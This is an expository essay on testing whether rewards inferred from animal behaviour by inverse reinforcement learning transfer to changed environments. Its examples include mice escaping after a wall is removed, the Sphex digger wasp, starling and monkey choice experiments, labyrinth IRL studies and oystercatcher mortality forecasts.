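Mice run for shelter when they hear a sudden loud noise. Philip Shamash and Tiago Branco's group at University College London used this instinct to test how mice respond when a route changes, with a setup described in *Protocol to Study Spatial Subgoal Learning Using Escape Behavior in Mice* (Shamash and Branco, 2022). A mouse spends 20 minutes exploring a round platform, 92 centimeters across, with a shelter on one side and a 50-centimeter wall across the middle. While the mouse is in the shelter, the experimenter quietly removes the wall. The next time the mouse wanders to the far side, a crashing sound sends it running.

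A reward for safety, combined with planning on an up-to-date map, predicts that the mouse will run straight to the shelter after the wall is removed. A policy fitted while the wall was there predicts that the mouse will first run to where the end of the wall used to be. Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, found that 42 percent of escapes headed for that spot. The scoring rule would count only about 5 percent of ordinary escapes on an open platform as detours, so scoring error cannot explain this figure.

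The infants who watched a circle jump over an obstacle expected it to go straight once the obstacle was gone. An observer who expected the same of these mice would have been wrong nearly half the time. Haste doesn't explain the mice's behavior, because *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) reports that mice in the group's original study also ran toward where an obstacle's edges had been when they were looking for food and had no threat to escape.

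By controlling what the mice could practice, Shamash and colleagues showed that the animals had learned more than a fixed movement. Whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line during exploration, light delivered to its motor cortex made it stop and turn. This prevented particular runs without changing the platform or what the mouse could see.

| What the mice could do before the wall disappeared | Escapes toward the missing edge |
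|---|---|
| Explore freely | 42% of 26 |
| Explore, but never run from the far side to the edge | 13% of 23 |
| Make this run twice, but not again | 65% of 23 |
| Run to the edge, but not on from there to the shelter | 55% of 23 |
| Run to the edge from neighboring places, but not from where the alarm would sound | 63% of 19 |

Mice that had never run to the edge mostly ran straight to the shelter after the wall was gone, although they had inspected the wall as thoroughly as the others. One or two runs were enough to establish the detour, whereas even simple lever training takes tens of trials. The mice in the last row fled to the edge from a place where they had never begun such a run, which is also evidence against a policy that links exact positions to movements. But when the alarm sounded close to the shelter, mice ran directly to it. A policy could still describe this behavior if it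 divided the platform into regions and assigned a destination to each.

Mice choose escape routes more successfully in some other experiments. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice explored a set of raised runways for about ten minutes before an alarm. Those whose central runway led straight to the shelter chose it in 60 percent of escapes, compared with 18 percent for those whose central runway was a dead end. Each mouse knew only one layout, so the experiment shows that mice can quickly learn which route works, but not that they can abandon a route they have already learned.

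*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* comes closer to a cross-environment test with a new starting point. Mice learned to run from home to food at one place, and later from home to food at another. The experimenters then removed the food and tested whether the mice would go directly from the second place to the first, a path on which they had never received food. The mice could take this shortcut. A policy consisting only of the two trained routes would not include it, but a remembered goal and a map are enough to produce it.

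### Storing a forecast of future states

An animal can pursue a reward and still take an outdated route. It may avoid the work of planning by storing a forecast of where it usually ends up, which researchers call the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* attributes the idea to Dayan. For each state $s$, the animal stores the number of visits it expects to make to every state $s'$ from then on, and counts later visits for less. If $M(s,s')$ is this number and $r(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$, the value of $s$ is

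$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s'), \qquad M = I + \beta T + \beta^2 T^2 + \cdots$$

Here $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the animal's present policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is the discount factor. Each successive power of $T$ gives the probabilities one step further ahead. *Reward Bases* points out that an animal that has stored $M$ can calculate correct values as soon as the rewards change, because it only has to multiply by the new $r$. But if the transitions change, every term after the first is out of date.

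Suppose a mouse can enter a left or a right passage. Each leads through its own small chamber to a room. The left room holds food worth 10, and the right room holds food worth 1. If we ignore discounting, the mouse has stored that the left passage leads to one visit to the left room and none to the right room. The left passage is therefore worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10, and the right passage is worth 1.

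Now the experimenter swaps the foods and places the mouse directly in the rooms to discover the change. Its stored forecast is still correct, so it values the left passage at 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and switches to the right. Suppose the experimenter instead leaves the food alone, switches the doors so that each chamber leads to the opposite room, and places the mouse in the chambers to discover this. The mouse should switch here too, but its forecast for the left passage still includes one visit to the left room, so it keeps valuing that passage at 10 until it has walked the whole route again.

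| What the experimenter swaps | Animal with a fixed policy | Animal with a stored forecast | Animal that plans with a full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food in the two rooms | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right |
| The rooms the chambers lead to | Goes left | Goes left | Goes right |

Psychologists ran nearly this experiment with 58 people. In each of twenty games, participants watched sequences of three images that ended in a reward, and rated which of two starting images led to more reward. They then saw only the second and third images, with either the rewards or the connections between the images swapped, and rated the starting images again. Someone who plans fully should change their ratings equally after either kind of swap, while someone who relies on stored values shouldn't change them at all.

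People adjusted to both changed rewards and changed connections, but more to changed rewards (p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer when the connections had changed. This pattern fits a mixture of stored forecasts and full planning, in which people do some of the slower planning when the stored forecast would mislead them. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, found the same difference between changed rewards and changed connections.

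The stored forecast depends on the individual's policy as well as on the doors. If a lot of food appears in a side room that the mouse has always passed by, the food adds nothing to the value of the passage, because the mouse's forecast contains no visits to that room. The castle experiment therefore included a game in which only the amounts of reward changed, but the change called for a different choice partway through. The successor representation predicts that people will struggle with this change too, even though they have to learn only about rewards.

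A planner that learned about new connections more slowly than about new rewards could produce a similar gap. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated such a planner as an alternative explanation, using a task with the same kinds of change. In the experiment with images, people did not learn the new rewards sooner than the new connections, which counts against this explanation.

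### Which simulated animal behaves like the mice?

Shamash and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner on a grid version of their platform, with the shelter as the only reward. Several of them, including one that stored action values and one with a successor representation, kept running to where the edge of the wall had been. A planner that revised its map after every step found the direct route in 94 percent of runs. A planner that needed repeated observations before it removed the wall from its map took the old detour, so even an animal that plans can fail the test if it updates its map slowly.

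The successor representation alone did not match the mice. Some mice explored the platform with the wall but no shelter, and later ran straight to a shelter after the wall was removed and the shelter added. The simulated agent that used this stored forecast always ran to where the wall's edge had been, because it had learned routes around the wall without needing a reward. It also failed to reproduce the last row of the table of escapes. After an invisible line had blocked some of its runs, it usually went around both the line and the wall, while the mice ran through the line.

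The agent that came closest slowly learned the value of moving from one region to another, and used a fast planner only when this learning had produced no worthwhile option. Shamash and colleagues add that the fast method might just be an instinct to run toward a recently visited shelter. This combination of methods may also explain why mice can take a new shortcut between two feeding places, where they have no memorized route, yet keep using a detour that has worked before.

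An IRL algorithm that assumed full planning on an accurate map would explain the detours by assigning a high reward to the missing edge, which would be false in the simulations. The observer could do better by keeping the shelter as the reward and replacing the assumed planner with a model of how the animal learns. To check whether an animal has a fixed policy or a stored forecast, the experimenter could move the reward without changing the walls, since only an animal with the forecast should adjust at once.

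### The wasp that repeats itself

Philosophers and computer scientists have long used a digger wasp as an example of an animal without real goals. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp brings a paralyzed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She supposedly did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous.

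A reward for having the cricket in the burrow, together with a planner that remembers the last inspection, predicts that the wasp will soon skip the visit, whereas a fixed policy predicts that she will repeat it forever. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the evidence for endless repetition back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found it mixed. In 1879 Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but he also tested a second colony of the same species, whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts.

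Later observers found the same variety. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she took her prey straight in after four, four and seven repetitions. In another species the repetitions stopped after twenty at most, and in a third after three or four. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places. Neither prediction fits all of these wasps. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern and took the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

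Repeating the visit may also be sensible. Some wasps use it to turn around, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought it was probably also a way to deal with prey that easily gets stuck in the entrance. For a wasp that can only turn around inside, the visit is part of pulling in the cricket, and a planner that took her body into account would repeat it too. An observer who leaves this constraint out of the description of the environment will wrongly conclude that the repeated visit is pointless.

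The same family of wasps adapts well to other changes. One species keeps several nests and revisits each to check on the larva and its food. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced a natural nest with a plaster one so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought according to what they had found on inspection, and one inspection could affect their behavior until the next day. A policy that only listed the wasp's actions in order would not have predicted this, but a policy that used the number of caterpillars as an input could do so without a reward function.

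The story may be better evidence about people than about wasps. Keijzer suggests that it spread so easily partly because people automatically sort what they see into agents and non-agents, and the wasp seems to switch from one to the other.

### New pairs of juices

An experimenter can also keep the outcomes and routes the same and offer old options in new combinations. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains transitivity with the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, so we expect the diner to choose lobster over salmon. Giving each dish a single reward guarantees this choice, because rewards are numbers and can be ranked. A policy with a separate entry for each menu could have the diner choose salmon, and it makes no prediction for a menu that wasn't in the data used to fit it.

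With juices in varying amounts, a reward makes a more exact prediction. Suppose a monkey is as willing to take one drop of apple juice as two drops of grape juice, and one drop of grape juice as three drops of tea. If value is proportional to quantity, one drop of apple juice should be worth 2 × 3 = 6 drops of tea, even if the monkey has never had to choose between them. In general, if $n_{AB}$ is the number of drops of $B$ that are worth one drop of $A$,

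$$n_{AC} = n_{AB} \times n_{BC}.$$

This equation could fail even if the monkey has a consistent reward. If the monkey tires of grape juice faster than of tea, two drops of grape juice may be worth fewer than six drops of tea. Its choices would still be transitive, but the observer would need to know how the value of each drink changes with the amount.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for values of this kind in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain where damage impairs economic choice. They recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons responded to the value of an offered juice whether it was on the left or the right. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2008) adds that the response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was available. If a monkey's choices follow such signals, they will be transitive,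 and values measured from two pairs of juices should carry over to the third pair. The recordings thus suggest a mechanism for transfer, but the monkey's choices would have to confirm that the values do transfer.

The neurons do adapt in another way. When a juice comes in a wider range of amounts, the neurons that encode its value respond less strongly to each additional drop. If the range for apple juice doubled while the range for grape juice stayed the same, a brain that simply compared the two responses would treat a drop of apple juice as worth half as much as before. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range did not affect monkeys' preferences, so some later step in the decision must correct for the adaptation.

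This is good evidence that the value of a juice stays the same when the range changes, but it doesn't favor a reward over every policy, because a policy fitted to the juices and amounts on offer would also predict no change. In Bavard and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people facing a new choice still seemed to value symbols relative to the range of prizes in the old pair. The results may differ because the monkeys could see what was on offer, while the people had to remember what each symbol had been worth.

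### What starlings remember

Starlings' choices also depend on the context in which they learned the options. Suppose a starling learns that a red key and a green key each bring food after 10 seconds. In training, red is paired with a key that takes 20 seconds and, in separate sessions, green is paired with one that takes 5. The experimenter then offers red and green together for the first time. A reward for getting food quickly predicts no preference. A policy that repeats old choices predicts red, because red was the faster key in its old pair and green was the slower key in its own.

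Starlings can prefer one option to another that is equal in absolute terms, depending on the context in which they learned about each. The review *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* rules out misremembered delays as the explanation, because a starling's behavior while it waits shows when it expects the food, and these expectations are accurate in both contexts. If the bird had misremembered the delays, a reward for quick food could still be correct, and the error would be in the bird's beliefs.

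Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, conclude that starlings choose an option by how much benefit they remember getting from it, even when they know its physical properties accurately. An observer could include this remembered benefit in the reward, but would have to know the context in which the bird learned about each option, as with Bavard and colleagues' symbols.

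The remembered benefit and the repeated choice both predict red, so this test cannot separate them. An experimenter could separate them by teaching the bird about each key on its own. A bird that has never chosen between keys has no choice to repeat, so any preference must come from what it has learned about each one. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, note that foraging animals usually meet opportunities one at a time, so this training is also closer to a starling's normal life. In the model they tested, the bird responds to each option as if it were the only one, even when several appear together. If that is right, an observer could predict a starling's choice between two keys from how readily it accepts each key by itself.

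Hunger can produce a similar change in preference without any effect of memory. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that adding an inferior third option changed which of the other two options starlings chose. Neither a fixed reward nor the softmax formula allows this. But starlings have to learn about a set of options by using it, and a set with a poor option can leave them with different energy reserves. The effect appeared only when the birds' reserves differed between the sets. A reward that depended on those reserves could have predicted the change, while one fitted without that information would have made the birds look irrational.

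## Reward models fitted to recorded animal behavior, and forecasts in altered habitats

Researchers who spoil a rat's food or remove a wall from a mouse's environment usually assume they know what the animal wants. Others record animals moving freely and infer the reward with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists early examples with flocking pigeons, migrating shearwaters, and rats in a square arena, whose inferred rewards changed after training. The main studies in this field rely almost entirely on tests with held-out data.

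### Worms on a temperature gradient

The worm *C. elegans* associates food with the temperature at which it grew up. On a surface that is warmer at one end, a well-fed worm moves toward that temperature, while a worm that starved at that temperature moves away from it. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) grew worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate and tracked them for an hour. They used three temperature ranges: 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C.

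A worm can't tell where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state $s$ by the temperature it feels and how fast that temperature is changing. They assumed that a worm making no effort keeps moving in roughly the same direction, which gives a probability $p(s' \mid s)$ for each next state. Steering away from this default has a cost. The best trade-off between reward and cost is

$$\pi(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\,e^{v(s')}}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid s)\,e^{v(y)}},$$

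where $v(s')$ is the total reward, minus costs, that the worm can expect from state $s'$ on. The algorithm finds the values that make the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for giving similar states very different values. The researchers can then calculate the reward from the values.

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. They favored warming below that temperature and cooling above it, and also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. Worms that had starved at 20°C avoided that temperature, and seemed to respond only to the temperature, not its rate of change. The researchers fitted the starved worms separately, so they did not test whether a single reward that included hunger could predict the behavior of both groups.

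To check the model, they divided the recordings into nine parts, fitted the values to eight and predicted the ninth, repeating this for each part. A model that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted the worms' movements better than one that used temperature alone (p = 0.0002). This is evidence about what the worms sense, but because both models are reward models, comparing them doesn't test whether the worms follow a reward.

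The three temperature ranges would allow a cross-environment test, in which the observer fits the model to two of them and predicts behavior in the third. But success would not favor the reward over a policy with the same inputs. The three gradients are equally steep, so for the worm they differ only in starting temperature. A rule such as "if it is colder than 20°C, keep going while it gets warmer" would transfer to the third range just as well.

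### Mice in a labyrinth

Several later studies use recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which mice roamed a dark labyrinth for a night. Its corridors branch like a tree, with 127 junctions and ends. Ten thirsty mice could get water at the end of one corridor, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice were not thirsty and had no water port. The thirsty mice learned the route after only about ten successes, but exploration still took up 90 percent of the animals' time in the maze. A fixed reward for water would therefore describe little of what they did.

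Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change over time:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map" that gives every place $s$ in the maze a score, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. The weights change gradually. The researchers selected 200 similar trips by thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 of them and predicted the other 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at the entrance. About six seconds into a trip, the entrance became more rewarding than the water. For the other mice, the fitted maps were an entrance map and an "explore" map with rewards at many places throughout the maze.

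The changing reward predicted the held-out trips much better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward. This shows that the mice's behavior changed during a trip. A policy that changed during the trip could also capture this, but the comparison did not include one. Selecting similar trips also made the test easier, because each held-out trip resembled those used for fitting.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) replaced the gradual changes with sudden switches between a few rewards. Its method predicted the labyrinth mice's behavior better than the gradual-change method did, and the paper concluded that animals' intentions change in steps. In a simulated grid, however, its method also did better when both methods used only one reward, so part of its advantage probably comes from how it solves for the reward. *Learning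 Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior* (Wang, Ke et al., 2025) has since returned to arguing for continuous change, describing behavior as a shifting mixture of basic movement patterns.

Ke and colleagues let the reward depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its present one, and let the chance of switching goals depend on where the mouse is. They cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80 percent of them and predicted the rest. They found three goals, which they labeled water, home and explore. Both additions improved the held-out predictions, and basing the reward on three or four locations improved them further.

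Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used a neural network to determine which reward is active at each step. On the same 238 stretches, their model's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model (closer to zero is better). But the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step. If the held-out score uses the network's output, as the paper's equations suggest, the model's prediction of each action is based partly on that action itself.

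Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and one reward predicts left with probability 0.9 while another predicts right with probability 0.9. A network that receives the turn as input can select the matching reward each time and assign every turn a probability of 0.9, but a forecast made before the turn could do no better than 0.5 on average.

In the newest of these studies, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred a small set of goals that mice switched between while catching crickets. For other mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they inferred rewards that changed gradually. Their models predicted held-out actions and generated long sequences of behavior that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating these sequences is a harder test than predicting the next action, as the experiments with Centaur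 showed, but it doesn't test the models in a changed environment.

### Comparing rewards with fitted policies

Rosenberg and colleagues had already built models that predict a mouse's next turn in the labyrinth without using a reward function. The best of them leave about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for guessing among three equally likely turns. Rosenberg and colleagues offered the 1.24-bit figure as a benchmark for other models, but Ashwood and colleagues, Ke and colleagues, and Sheng and colleagues mainly compared their inferred rewards with other rewards.

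Ke and colleagues did include fitted policies in a second experiment, which used recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena. Software had divided the mice's behavior into short units such as sniffing, rearing and pausing. The researchers kept the nine most frequent units and selected 159 sequences of 300 units each. They treated the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action. Like the reward model, the two competing policies switched between hidden modes, but each mode had its own probabilities for the next unit instead of a reward. All four versions of the reward model predicted the held-out sequences better than either policy.

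This is not necessarily evidence that the mice follow rewards, because any policy without zero probabilities can be restated by setting the reward in each mode to the log of the policy's action probabilities. A reward model without memory and a policy with the same switching rule can therefore make the same predictions. If one predicts held-out data better, the difference must come from how the researchers fitted the models, perhaps because one method was less likely to settle on extreme probabilities.

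The arena experiment also offers little opportunity for a cross-environment test. In the model, choosing to sniff next is the same as sniffing next, so there are no transition dynamics for an experimenter to change.

Brain recordings could provide separate evidence about rewards. Ke and colleagues compared each mode's inferred rewards with the mice's dopamine levels and found correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 in two modes, but only 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three. To show that the inferred rewards add information, researchers would have to check that these rewards match dopamine better than movement probabilities do.

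A policy with memory is a stronger alternative to a reward model than a policy that responds only to the present state. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026) fits policies with a few internal states to the behavior of mice choosing between two water ports. One port gives water on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent, and after each trial the two probabilities have a 2 percent chance of swapping. The paper fits the policies to 126 sequences and tests them on 33 others. Such a policy can switch ports after a run of failures without maximizing a reward function.

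### Silencing neurons in rats

*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2021) came closest to predicting what an animal does after a change. The rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then let go within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. The researchers recorded 30 neurons in one rat over 104 trials and 33 in another over 184 trials.

The researchers first inferred a reward for holding and for releasing the lever in each fifth of a second. This reward reproduced each rat's release times exactly, but the method guarantees an exact match for any behavior. They then fitted a formula that calculates the reward from the activity of the recorded neurons. Some of these neurons connect an area that prepares movements to one that carries them out. The researchers set the activity of a random 60 percent of these connecting neurons to zero in the formula, recalculated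 the reward and ran the planner again. The simulated rats took longer to release the lever after the vibration.

In four other rats, the researchers used light to silence neurons of the same kind on a quarter of the trials. These rats also reacted more slowly, though the size of the effect differed from that in the simulation. Kalweit and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of different rats.

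The forecast got the direction right, but a guess would have done so half the time. The change was in the rats' brains, not their surroundings, and the researchers modeled it as a change in the reward, so they did not test whether the original reward transfers. A policy that takes the same neurons' activity as input could also make a forecast by setting those inputs to zero, but the researchers did not compare the reward model with such a policy.

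The longer version of *NeuRL* (2022) compares its method with fitted policies in a held-out test on the two recorded rats. The fitted policies are two classifiers that predict directly from neural activity whether the rat will release the lever. The table shows how often each method predicted the exact fifth of a second in which the rat released it.

| Method | Rat 1 (%) | Rat 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
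| Inferred reward and planner | 36 | 44 |
| Neural network classifier | 21 | 34 |
| Simple linear classifier | 15 | 33 |
| Random choice | 4 | 12 |

The reward method clearly did better, but perhaps not because of the neurons. The inferred reward for each moment is the same in every trial, and the network's inputs included the time since the start of the trial. The network could have learned the reward from the time alone and predicted much the same release time in every trial. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to compare the method with a rule that always predicts the rat's most common release time.

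### What each study tested

| Study | Animals and data | What the reward depends on | Compared with | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Worms on three temperature gradients | Temperature and its rate of change | A reward that depends on temperature alone | Held-out |
| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 trips by thirsty mice, 207 by others | Location, with weights that drift over time | Fixed rewards, random policy | Held-out |
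| Zhu and colleagues | Mice in the labyrinth | State, action and current goal | Ashwood and colleagues' model | Held-out |
| Ke and colleagues, labyrinth | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Present and past locations, action and current goal | Fixed reward, simpler switching rewards | Held-out |
| Ke and colleagues, arena | 159 sequences of 300 units | Present and next unit, and current goal | Fixed reward, two fitted policies | Held-out |
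| Sheng and colleagues | The same 238 stretches | Location, action and current goal | Fixed rewards, Ke and colleagues' model | Held-out |
| Jha and colleagues | Mice hunting crickets, mice learning a labyrinth | Goals that switch or change gradually | The animals' own performance | Held-out, generated behavior |
| Kalweit and colleagues, release times | 2 rats, 288 trials | Time in the trial, estimated from neurons and a clock | Two fitted policies, random choice | Held-out |
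| Kalweit and colleagues, silenced neurons | Model of 2 rats, experiment on 4 others | Time in the trial, estimated from neurons | Only the real rats | Changed brain activity |

None of these studies appears to have inferred a reward in one environment, kept it fixed and used it to predict the animal's behavior in another. No later animal study seems to have done so either, though one may exist, since the work is spread over several fields. Sheng and colleagues describe inferred rewards as "transferable across dynamics", but they did not test this on the mice, and successfully predicting held-out behavior does not show that the rewards transfer.

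### Why changing rewards fit easily and transfer poorly

In a model with switching goals, the probability of the next action is an average over the possible goals $z$:

$$P(a_t \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid \text{past})\,\pi_z(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Like Centaur, the model bases its predictions partly on what the animal has already done in the held-out recording. If a mouse has taken three turns toward the water, the model assigns a higher probability to the mouse wanting water and predicts the fourth turn well.

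The equation also describes a policy that switches between several habits $\pi_z$. As in the arena, if rewards can depend on actions, a model that switches between rewards can reproduce any such policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Ashwood and colleagues' model is more restricted because its rewards depend only on location.

Adding goals also makes the model more flexible. When Sheng and colleagues increased the number of goals from one to six, the held-out log-likelihood improved with each addition, from −0.87 to −0.52. They warn that goals beyond the true number divide the behavior into pieces that nobody can name. They chose three goals for the labyrinth, although more goals scored better, partly because the improvement slowed after three and partly to match Ke and colleagues.

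To predict behavior in a new environment from a reward that changes over time, the observer must also predict when the reward will change. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, the entrance becomes more attractive than the water after about six seconds. If the experimenter doubled the length of every corridor and the weights still depended on elapsed time, the model mouse would turn back before it reached the water. A real mouse would probably keep going until it had drunk. But when the recorded trips are similar, the mice reach the water at about the same time in each, so the record doesn't show whether they turn back because of the time or because they have drunk.

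A reward that depends on history can also encode facts about the environment. Ke and colleagues inferred that in the explore mode, a mouse at the water port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and only 0.4 for staying. They attribute this to the 90-second wait between drinks. If the experimenter let water flow continuously, the inferred reward, left unchanged, would still favor leaving, while a thirsty mouse would probably stay and drink. An observer could avoid this error by including the time since the last drink in the state and rewarding only the water. The planner would then compute when leaving is worthwhile.

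Learning makes it hard to separate rewards from beliefs. A mouse may want water equally all night but only gradually discover where the water is. If the observer models the mouse as knowing the whole maze from the start, the mouse's growing knowledge will look like a growing reward for reaching the water port. The observer would then carry the high reward over to a new maze and fail to predict that the mouse must start learning again.

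The labyrinth would suit a real test. It branches like a tree, so only one route connects any two places without backtracking. An experimenter could open a door between two branches to create a shortcut to the water, and let the mice find it. A planner using the frozen water map predicts that thirsty mice will take the shortcut, while a policy fitted to their old turns predicts that they will go the long way around. Moving the water port would be a less useful test of these models, because their maps assign reward to a place, not to the water.

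### Forecasting deaths among oystercatchers

Ecologists have made forecasts for changed environments and checked them, but they assumed the animals' objective rather than inferring it. Stillman, Goss-Custard and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting mortality in novel environments*, asked how shorebirds would fare if people built on their feeding grounds or harvested more shellfish. Like Haavelmo and Lucas, they doubted that past statistical relations would hold under new conditions. But they argued that animals would still act to maximize their fitness, meaning their chances of surviving and reproducing.

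Researchers built a model of oystercatchers, which feed on mussels at low tide. Each simulated bird makes the decisions that are best for its own fitness, and the model calculates how many birds starve over the winter. They adjusted the model to match starvation rates from 1976 to 1980, then predicted the rates for other years up to 1991, when there were more birds. The model correctly predicted that mortality would rise as the birds became more crowded.

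The model also predicted reasonably well how long the birds fed at low tide, when in winter they starved, and when they began to look for extra food in fields at high tide. These results matter because a forecast of deaths alone could be right even if the birds behaved quite differently than the model predicted.

*Test of a behavior-based individual-based model* (Goss-Custard, Burton and colleagues, 2006) tested a model of the same type on shorebirds that had lost part of their tidal feeding grounds. The researchers adjusted one parameter to match the model to mortality before the loss. The model then predicted a 3.65 percent increase in mortality, and the observed increase was 3.17 percent. *An individual behaviour-based model can predict shorebird mortality* (2003) applied the approach to oystercatchers on the Wash, a large bay in eastern England, and predicted how mortality varied from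 year to year.

These forecasts are much closer to cross-environment tests than anything in the IRL studies of animals. But nobody inferred the objective from the birds' behavior, so the forecasts don't show that IRL would have found it. They test fitness maximization together with many assumptions about food, energy and competition.

The energy assumptions may account for much of the model's predictive success, because a bird that can't find enough food will starve whatever it is trying to maximize. Stillman and colleagues found that the predictions depended more on the overall energy figures than on the figures for behavior. When they replaced the detailed account of foraging with a simple curve relating a bird's food intake to the amount of mussels, the model kept much of its predictive power.

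A match with observed mortality also doesn't show that a simpler rule would have done worse. The habitat loss mainly crowded the birds together, so a curve fitted to mortality and crowding in earlier years might also have predicted the increase in mortality, if crowding had varied enough in those years.

The oystercatcher model has one clear advantage over the labyrinth maps. Its objective depends on survival and food, not on particular places. If a mussel bed disappears, a reward for visiting that bed doesn't distinguish between the remaining beds, but a bird that needs food should go to the best bed it can still reach. Researchers could use IRL to infer how much weight birds give to food, travel and competition from their choices of mussel bed in uncrowded winters. They could then hold those weights fixed, predict the birds' choices in crowded winters, and compare the predictions with those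 of a fitted policy that uses the same information about each bed.
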